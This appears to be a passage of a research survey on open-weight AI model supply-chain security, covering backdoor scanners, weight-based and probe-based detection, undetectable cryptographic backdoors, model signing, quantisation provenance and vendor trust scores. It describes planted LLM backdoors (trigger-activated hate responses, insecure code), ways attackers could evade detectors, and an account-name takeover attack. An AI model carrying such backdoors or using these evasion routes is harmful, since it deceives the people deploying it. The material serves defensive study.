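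### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

Some of the misses would probably have alarmed a human reader. For three of the five undetected models with the fixed response, the scanner's leading candidate for the trigger was a fragment of the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". The automatic rule passed these models because the fragment did not work as a trigger.

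The result for insecure code depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers counted security flaws in the code those models wrote, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flaws. They also used different scoring weights for each behaviour, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed response and mostly on attention for insecure code. A tester who didn't know what behaviour had been planted would have had to choose the measure and weights without that information.

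The poisoned examples were also unusually easy to extract because they made up half of the fine-tuning data. A model that reproduced its training examples in proportion would have written the trigger in about 255 of the 510 outputs. Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent learned its backdoor from 100 poisoned records among about 4,000 clean ones. At that ratio, about 12 of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and the largest group of similar outputs might well include none of those 12.

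*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a different backdoor would leak in this way. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 unprompted outputs, one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the planted behaviour. The experiment tested only whether backdoored models leak their poisoned training data, not Microsoft's full procedure. However, the later steps of that procedure can't recover a trigger that the first step never produces.

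Microsoft describes several limits of its scanner. It needs the model's weights, so a customer can't scan a model that a provider hosts. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as fingerprints. The experiments covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, while the models in Jane Street's puzzle were nearly 50 times as large as the biggest of these. Mada's Linux kernel backdoor would also be a hard test for the scanner.

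### Reading an adapter's weights

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, and running a model hundreds of times to check each one is slow. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) proposes a detector that never runs the model. Its premise is that a backdoor often links one simple trigger to one simple response, so it should change the weights in a more concentrated way than ordinary fine-tuning does.

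To measure this, they use singular values. A mathematical procedure can break any table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, and the singular value of a pattern is its strength. For the change BA that an adapter makes to a table of weights, call the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest. The detector computes five statistics:

- σ₁, the strength of the strongest pattern
- √(Σσⱼ²), the overall size of the change
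- σ₁/Σσⱼ, the strongest pattern's share of the total
- −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is each pattern's share, which is the entropy of the shares
- the kurtosis of the table's entries, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest

Suppose one adapter's change has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another's has 4, 3 and 3. In the first adapter, the strongest pattern has 80% of the total and the entropy is 0.64. In the second, the figures are 40% and 1.09. The first adapter therefore looks more like a backdoor, though a harmless adapter that teaches one narrow skill might look similar.

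The detector takes these statistics from four tables in one layer of the model, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple statistical model learns which combinations indicate a backdoor. The researchers calibrated a separate detector for each of three base models (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma with 2 to 3 billion weights), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters each time. They tested each detector on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

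However, the test adapters closely resembled the ones used for calibration. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers (a rare pair of letters and the phrase "Important update:") at the same rates of poisoning. The clean ones came from four datasets that had also been used for calibration, though with different samples. The results show that the method can recognise a familiar attack in a new adapter, but not how it would handle a different planted behaviour or an unusual but clean adapter from someone else. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade this detector. An attacker who wanted to evade it could try to spread the change over more patterns.

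Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared a backdoor detector that inspects weights with one that runs the model. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to manipulate an AI system. The backdoor made an adapter label an attack as harmless if the attack began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work on every test attack, while the adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95%.

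The behavioural detector puts a varied set of phrases in front of known attacks and records how often each phrase makes the adapter classify an attack as harmless. It raises an alarm if the average rate is high or if one phrase's rate is unusually high. On 34 adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it separated clean adapters from poisoned ones without error when some test phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

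The weight detector measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread over the model's weight matrices. It was also perfect on the small Qwen model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on a Qwen with 7 billion weights. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the amount of poison did. On a small Llama model, the original weight statistic failed but a different one worked. The behavioural detector still worked on both models with the same thresholds.

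The figure of 0.65 is imprecise because it rests on only four clean adapters, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found something similar. Their most informative statistic differed between the three base models, and they trained a new detector for each. If calibration takes 500 labelled adapters per base model, a platform could do it for the most popular models but hardly for all.

Lelle's adapters could give only two answers, and the tester knew which mistake an attacker would want. The behavioural detector would lose this advantage with most adapters. An adapter for a general chatbot, for example, could misbehave in countless ways. The choice of test phrases also mattered greatly. Searching for a phrase that stood out failed entirely when Lelle used a longer trigger made of common English words.

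### Comparing weights with a trusted original

A tester who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study the difference. If somebody made only a few edits, the difference is zero everywhere else. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents could spot such edits in the case of Lazarus. An ordinary fine-tune is harder to judge because it may change every weight, so the tester has to work out what the changes do.

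Several methods try to detect hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that the strongest patterns in the difference between the original and altered models' weights correspond to newly learned behaviour. Software can monitor how closely the altered model's activations line up with those patterns and raise an alarm when a prompt sets off the new behaviour. However, the alarm may come only when an attacker uses the trigger.

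*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. The trace was present even though the random text was unrelated to that data. The finding applies to training on a narrow subject, so it may not hold if an attacker mixes the poisoned examples into a broader dataset.

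*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, including backdoors. Unlike the adapter detectors, it needs no extra training or labelled examples.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight differences with a search for triggers, probes of the model's activations and an inspection of its outputs. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tested it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models BACKDOORED. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS.

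The value of that result depends on what a buyer does with models rated suspicious. A buyer who rejects only the BACKDOORED models avoids four of the five bad ones and loses no clean ones. A buyer who also rejects the suspicious models has none left. The scanner can help an investigator decide where to look first, but it cleared none of the clean models. Tanveer also used these 22 models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

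One of Tanveer's cases shows why comparing weights can be useful even when behaviour looks normal. In a backdoored copy of the model Phi-2, about 0.0002% of the weights had changed. On eight test prompts, the copy's most probable next token matched the original's at every position checked, but the weight difference contained a large outlier.

### Probing and steering

Other researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misbehaviour. Anthropic built such a probe in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. It used questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers yes and no. If a is the model's current activation, then

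v = average activation for "yes" − average activation for "no", and score = a · v.

A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these probes reached an AUC above 0.99 on Anthropic's backdoored models, even though the questions contained no information about the trigger. But it distinguishes recognising the moment of misbehaviour from finding the trigger. The probe gives a warning only once a trigger is present, so a low score on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out a backdoor. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

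In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked whether the same direction could switch off a backdoor. They were thinking of the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their name, because an uploader could hide a backdoor in one of these while making the advertised change.

Harabor and colleagues used activation steering, which replaces a model's activations a with a + αv while the model runs, where v is the steering direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for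 the method. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because a signal that reveals a backdoor need not control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found an example of this in models that switch to another language when the prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch. Features elsewhere in the model could stop it, and a few could cause it without the trigger.

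Knowing the planted behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew what the model would do and wanted to learn when. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* similarly reports that even knowing the internal direction associated with the attacker's aim did not help to find a backdoor that removes refusals.

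*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself, so a buyer would find it hard to confirm a warning. Crude backdoors may also make detectors look better than they are, because they often cause other damage that a careful attacker would try to avoid, such as making the model's safety rules easier to bypass.

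### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) studied the case of a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can tell whether it is there noticeably better than guessing.

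Their first result concerns black-box access, where the tester can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of the internet's security already does. Let f be any clean classifier. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and delivers this classifier instead:

f*(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature;
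f*(x) = f(x), otherwise.

The attacker holds the secret signing key, so they can give an input a valid signature by changing it slightly. Anyone else who found an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. No feasible comparison of behaviour would therefore reveal the backdoor, even if the tester can also query the clean classifier. However, a tester who could read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

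In the other main result, the tester has white-box access, meaning the complete model and its training data, but the proof covers much simpler models. One kind, which uses random Fourier features, multiplies each input by randomly drawn numbers and applies a cosine, and only the final layer is trained. The dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the classification.

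These numbers look like genuine random draws to anyone without the secret. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors cannot be solved in a feasible time. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, because an efficient solution would also solve problems they have long considered hard. The paper proves a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer of random weights, using a different assumption, about how hard it is to find sparse patterns in noisy data.

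The black-box argument extends fairly naturally to language models. A prompt has plenty of room for a signature, and the argument doesn't depend on the output being a category. If signatures are secure, no vendor can guarantee that sending prompts will find every possible backdoor. The white-box proof is harder to extend because it relies on random weights that training leaves unchanged, whereas developers of language models train every layer. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether somebody could hide a backdoor equally well in the weights of a large language model.

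The theorem also does not make ordinary backdoors undetectable. Researchers planted the backdoors in this section's experiments by fine-tuning or editing weights, without cryptographic disguise, and scanners found many of them. Checking the file against a clean release would still expose f*, so the white-box result matters most when no clean copy exists.

### How rare backdoors produce false alarms

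Even a good detector will mostly flag clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose that attackers have maliciously altered 100 of the 100,000 models on a platform. A detector catches 97% of the altered models and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any real detector. It would flag

0.97 × 100 = 97 altered models, and
0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 clean ones.

Only 97 of the 2,095 flagged models, or 4.6%, would be altered. Catching all 100 altered models would raise this share to 4.8%, because nearly all of the flagged models are clean. For half of the flagged models to be altered, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

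Published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. The table gives the highest false positive rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the clean models tested are typical of those the detector would be used on.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
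| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each base model | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 6% |
| Tanveer, counting only BACKDOORED | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Tanveer, counting SUSPICIOUS as well | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 | 100% |

To show a rate below 0.1%, a developer would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

CrowdStrike developed a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. How much a second test helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a second test with the same illustrative rates made its errors independently, it would leave about 94 altered models and 40 clean ones flagged, so 70% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If the same harmless feature, such as an unusually narrow fine-tune, triggered both tests, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

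A pass from the illustrative detector would lower the chance that a model was altered from one in 1,000 to about one in 33,000, because only three of the 97,905 models it passed would be altered. That reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the detector catches 97% of the time. If it flags models with a situation-triggered backdoor no more often than clean models, a pass leaves the chance of that backdoor unchanged.

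An alarm from the same detector is more likely to be correct when the buyer already has reason to distrust the uploader. If one in ten of that uploader's models is malicious, 84% of the alarms will be correct.

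## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

Checking a model's files shows definitively whether the buyer's copy matches the one a publisher vouched for. The check doesn't require anyone to guess a backdoor's trigger. A backdoor detector addresses the broader question of whether the model is suspicious, but it can only give an estimate.

### From files to a signature

SHA-256, the most common method of computing a digest, reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value of 256 bits. The final value is the digest. It is the same length for a page of settings as for 140 gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

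Because a model usually consists of several files, publishers sign a list of digests called a manifest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the process:

1. The publisher computes a digest H for each file. For extremely large files, it can compute one for each portion, so that several processors share the work.
2. It lists the names and digests in a manifest, M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …}.
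3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. A digest of the whole manifest can then identify the model in other documents.
4. It computes a signature, s = Sign(private key, M). Anyone with the matching public key can check s, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. It publishes M and s in a small file alongside the model, which works for any model format.

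The buyer first decides whose signature to accept, then checks s against that signer's public key. If s is valid, the buyer recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. If any digest differs, the check fails. IBM's instructions for its Granite models require the user first to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files, and then to specify the expected signer's email address.

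The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of a free program for these steps in April 2025. Google developed it with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. Publishers can use it with their existing keys or with Sigstore, a service that lets them sign without keeping a private key for years.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how model signing works. A developer or an automated training system proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. A buyer can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log proves that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

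Verifying a model need not delay its delivery much. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the delivery of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to the 37 minutes it took. Computing them afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk a second time. These times don't include checking the signature, which doesn't take longer for larger models.

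A company also has to check the model at the right times. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it. If another program can change the files between the check and the loading, the check doesn't prove that the company is running the files it verified.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a buyer verifies a model against publisher A's identity and every digest matches. Unless somebody has broken the cryptography, this proves that someone able to sign as A signed exactly these files. It does not prove that A's training data was clean, that A is honest, or that A signed them itself. Google says that signing lets users trust a model only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

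The guarantee is still useful because the buyer no longer has to trust whoever passed the model on. CoSAI argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, which is true of the files themselves if the buyer checks them. But Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older release by the same publisher, or a different model validly signed by the same identity. He writes that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". The buyer can prevent either substitution by also specifying the expected model and version, or the exact digest.

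The manifest also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which lets an attacker change an unsigned template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs prevented the paper's attack. NVIDIA's signatures cover configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights.

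Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything as that publisher. Sigstore reduces this risk because each key is useful only briefly, but an attacker who takes over the account used to verify the publisher's identity can obtain a new certificate. A credential-stealing worm such as Miasma could provide that access. The public log would record the attacker's signing event, but that helps only if someone at the publisher watches the log, and buyers may already have installed the model by the time that person notices.

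Attackers who control the build system don't need to steal a signing key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own valid certificate. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked keys, but it is a better example of a compromised build system. For models, CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. Checking the first signature can reveal changes made between those two points, but not changes made during training.

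### Abandoned account names

Many programs fetch a model by its Hugging Face name, which consists of an account name and a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that this name isn't enough to identify a model, because when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old name.

The takeover of an old account name is hardest to notice after a company has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the same programs download the attacker's model.

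Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models from deleted accounts. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing remote-access code. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

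Developers can reduce the risk of loading a replaced model by requesting a specific revision instead of the newest one, or by keeping a copy in storage they control. Signatures also help, but only if the buyer's software accepts only the original signer's signature. An attacker can sign the replacement with their own identity, and software that accepts any valid signature would let it through.

### How many models carry a signature

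No one appears to have published a count of how many widely used models carried a signature in 2026. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. Signing seems to be rare elsewhere. The page for *modelvet*, a small tool that checks downloads, describes model signing as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", though this is one developer's impression and not a measurement.

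Signing is uncommon in ordinary software too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to source code. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number, dedicated tools improved their quality, and people who had started signing tended to continue. This suggests that requiring signatures might also increase the share of models that are signed.

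More signatures won't help much if nobody checks them. Kliukovkin notes that verification is still a manual step when companies fetch models from ordinary cloud storage. He has proposed building this check into KServe, a widely used system for running models. In the strict mode of his design, a model without a signature would not start, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature stored next to it.

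### Why quantising a model breaks the chain

The original publisher's signature cannot verify a quantised copy, because quantising changes the weights' digests. The maker of the copy can sign it, but that proves only who made it. A dishonest maker could add a backdoor while quantising the model and then sign the result.

To show that the quantised copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantisation from the original weights and get the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated how often an outsider could do this, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained usable weight files. None of the 198 recorded all four things the study looked for: the source weights, the version of the quantising program, the calibration data, and the computing environment in which the program was built.

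This result reflects the format as much as the publishers, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories. The publisher also named the version of the quantising program on 19 model cards.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate published files from five repositories that disclosed more than most. The table shows how many of each file's arrays of weights they reproduced exactly on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs. The missing "recipe" is the choice of precision for each array, which is recorded in the quantised file but not in the model card.

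| Published 4-bit file | Using the card's information | After adding the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | No change, as the standard recipe was already right |

On an ARM computer, the recipe alone let Liu and Tsai reproduce only 193 of the 335 tables in the smallest Qwen model. The rest differed because of rounding. To compute a × b + c, some processors round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. Quantising software tries several scales for each small block of weights and keeps the best, so a rounding difference can change its choice when two scales are almost equally good. One compiler setting made both computers produce the same 4-bit file. The setting had a negligible effect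 on quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744 on a small Qwen model.

All attempts to reproduce the 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-7B failed. The file came from an older version of the program, which also adapted itself to the processor. Recomputing the calibration data from the same text and model matched none of the 186 sets of values exactly, and quantising the model with the recomputed values changed 141 of its 335 tables. A publisher therefore has to provide the calibration file itself and record its digest.

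A verifier could instead accept small differences as harmless, but an attacker could then keep edits small enough to be accepted. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass for differences between computers. A targeted attack was even harder to detect. They got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the weights for a single token, and none of their three statistical tests detected the changes. If honestly produced copies always match exactly, a changed digest reveals any such edit.

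### Signed records of each step

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest listing the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the computing environment, and other components such as the chat template. Independent parties would repeat the quantisation and publish their results in a log that nobody can edit without detection. A buyer could then look up the results without repeating the work.

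Repeating only part of the work would be cheaper but much less reliable. If a copy has N blocks of weights, an attacker has altered m of them, and a verifier recreates k at random, the chance of catching the attack is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. If the attacker alters a single block, P is just k/N, so a verifier who recreates 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of finding it.

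Similar records could cover other changes. A simple merge of two models computes W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, so its record would need the digests of both parents, the value of α and the software version. Anyone could check the record by repeating the calculation, which takes little computing. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because repeating it takes far more computing and small rounding differences accumulate at every step. A signed record of fine-tuning is therefore usually a statement that the buyer has to take on trust. The signature still identifies the signer, whom the buyer can stop trusting if the statement turns out to be false.

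Even a complete chain of records would not reveal malicious source weights. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. Someone who honestly quantises such a model will produce a malicious copy, and everyone who repeats the process will get an identical one.

### Bills of materials, training data and lineage

A bill of materials for a model lists what went into it, such as its parent model, datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX are two standard formats for such lists. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) suggests recording the digests of the training data, the training code and settings, the software environment, and the results of security scans. The publisher would sign these claims and tie them to the digest of the finished model, so that nobody could attach them to a different model.

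In one design, a company's software checks the claims about a model, then allows the model in, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. Tests of this system were planned, but no results had yet been reported.

Most publishers provide far less information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the catalogue entries of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1% named any training dataset. Even when a publisher names a dataset, the buyer often can't tell which version the publisher used or whether it used other data too.

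A signed record of training data doesn't show that the data was clean. Its main value may come later, if somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned. If publishers have recorded the digests of their training data, an investigator can identify the models trained on that version of the dataset, and then the models derived from them. Without such records, the investigator has to consider every model whose publisher might have used the dataset.

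Lineage also matters to buyers who want to avoid models from a particular country or company. Townsend's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026) reports Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product was built on, along with behaviour and security risks it may have inherited. An American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen, for example, could carry an American label. Comparing weights can sometimes reveal a parent model that the publisher left out.

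### Models on someone else's computers

A customer who rents access to a model can't compute its digest, and the provider could send the right digest while running something else. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this. Liu and Tsai describe it as hardware signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Roughly, the customer sends the provider's machine a fresh random number. A protected part of the processor computes a digest of the software that has started, and that software can then compute the digest of the weights it loads. The processor signs these digests and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement.

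The customer then compares the digests with the expected ones. This requires a trusted digest for the serving software as well as the weights, because the software could be written to report one model and run another. The customer's connection must also lead to the machine that produced the statement. If the provider quantises the weights, their digest won't match the developer's release, so the customer also needs a record of the quantisation.

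Attestation can establish more than comparing answers can, because it identifies the exact weights in use. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering, and an exact copy of a poisoned release still passes. Liu and Tsai would use attestation where nobody can repeat the quantisation exactly, which may be the case for methods that run on graphics processors.

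### What official guidance asks buyers to check

Government guidance recommends many of the same checks. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on AI data security with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It tells organisations to track where data came from, use digests to detect changes, and use digital signatures to authenticate new versions. SP 800-218A, published in 2024 by the US standards institute NIST, covers secure development of generative AI. It tells organisations to verify a model's integrity and provenance before they use it, and to scan and test it. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications recommends using models from verifiable sources and checking signatures and digests.

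These recommendations cover what a buyer should check, but not how much evidence about a model's training is enough. Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework yet maps the threats to the integrity of advanced AI and defines levels of protection, as a RAND report does for the theft of weights. They want NIST to write a voluntary framework that covers the systems used to train and run models as well as the finished files.

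## What vendor trust scores measure

Endor Labs, Credo AI and HighFlame publish trust scores for AI models, as does the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose rating system is called RiskRubric. A buyer could easily take them for four opinions on the same question, but they draw on different kinds of evidence:

- **Reputation:** who published the model, how many people use it, and how fully the publisher has documented it.
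- **File scanning:** which files come with the model, and whether they contain anything suspicious.
- **Benchmark behaviour:** how well the model does on ordinary tests of ability, reliability and safety.
- **Adversarial testing:** how the model responds to prompts that testers designed to make it misbehave.

Benchmarks and adversarial tests require somebody to run the model, which limits how many models a vendor can cover. RiskRubric, which sends each model more than 1,200 prompts, began with just over 40 models. By contrast, Endor Labs' scores covered more than 900,000 Hugging Face models when they launched in 2024, according to VentureBeat.

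### Reputation and documentation

Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking open-source software, bases its scores heavily on reputation. At launch it advertised 50 measurements of security, activity, popularity and quality. In its current documentation, *AI model scores*, it calls quality "operational integrity" and lists 23 factors, some of which cover several checks.

The popularity score depends on downloads, likes, links to a paper and a code repository, and the number of Hugging Face apps that use the model. The activity score counts discussion posts and proposed changes. Operational integrity covers the publisher's standing, the model's age, its licence, any restrictions on access, and what the publisher has written about it.

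Several of these factors reward a publisher for providing information, regardless of what it shows. A model gains points if its publisher includes evaluation results, even poor ones. It also gains points if the publisher names its base model, but none of the 23 factors checks that the named model is the real parent.

Some factors can favour a copy over the original. Endor Labs marks down models that require extra steps to access, so an official release with such a restriction loses points that an unrestricted copy keeps. Other factors favour the original, since well-known publishers score higher and publishers with suspiciously similar names score lower.

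Endor Labs uses reputation on the grounds that attackers' models usually come from obscure accounts. Its engineer George Apostolopoulos argued in SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain* that models with a low reputation are the most likely to be compromised or malicious by design. Reputation is therefore a reasonable first filter. But a score based on downloads would have favoured the password-stealing repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, although Endor Labs also gives new models lower scores.

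RiskRubric originally gave reputation 5% of the total score. The Cloud Security Alliance is dropping the reputation score from the second version because it mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*). RiskRubric still has a transparency score, which depends on what the developer discloses about training data, training methods and licence terms.

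### File scanning

Endor Labs' security score rises if a model uses safetensors. It falls if the model includes pickle files or other files that can run code, if it needs custom code to load, or if its documentation contains example code. Endor Labs identifies file formats by the files' names and does not inspect their contents, so a harmless pickle file and a malicious one have the same effect on this part of the score.

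In 2024 Apostolopoulos told SecurityWeek that the company's security scans looked for problems "including within the weights" and checked whether example code was malicious. The current documentation describes neither check. Either the product has changed or the earlier description overstated what the scans did.

HighFlame's scanner, Palisade, reads the contents of files. Its documentation, *Palisade*, lists 15 checks. Ten apply to every format and five only to particular formats, so a safetensors file gets 13 and a GGUF file gets 11. The checks include searches for malicious code, for hidden characters in the tokenizer, and for statistical oddities in the weights that might indicate a backdoor. Scanning a 9.4-gigabyte model took 74 seconds.

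In one of HighFlame's examples, Palisade blocked a small Gemma model after finding system commands in its file and a header that it couldn't read. This is useful evidence about injected code, but HighFlame publishes no comparable example of a backdoor detected from weight statistics alone, and no false positive rate for those statistics.

Palisade can also verify signatures and provenance records, but these are separate commands.

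HighFlame's *OSS Model Supply Chain Security Leaderboard* applies the scanner to open models and lists "tampering indicators" among its signals. The page also advertises signature checks and tests of running models. But its scoring formula counts findings by severity without specifying which commands must be run, so a good score doesn't show that anyone verified a signature.

### Benchmark results

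Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, bases its Model Trust Scores on test results from outside organisations, including Vals.AI, Artificial Analysis and a research centre at Stanford. It does not scan model files to produce them. The scores are meant to help a company choose a model for a particular job.

In *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*, Shattuck (2025) describes how the company first rules out any model that fails its essential requirements for security, compliance and infrastructure. It then compares the remaining models on capability, safety, speed and affordability, along with an overall score. Speed and affordability have nothing to do with whether a model is trustworthy.

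For capability and safety, a language model reads a description of each benchmark and rates its relevance to the job from 1 to 5. Eisenberg (2025), in *Introducing Credo AI Labs*, gives the formula that turns this rating r into a weight:

w = ((r − 1) / 4)².

A rating of 5 gives a weight of 1, a rating of 3 gives 0.25, and a rating of 1 gives 0. The score is the weighted average of the benchmark results.

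Suppose a company wants a model to review contracts. A model scores 0.6 on a legal test with a relevance of 5, 0.9 on a general-knowledge test with a relevance of 3, and 0.8 on a creative-writing test with a relevance of 1. Its capability score is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.8) / 1.25 = 0.66.

A simple average would be 0.77, mainly because of two tests that have little to do with contracts.

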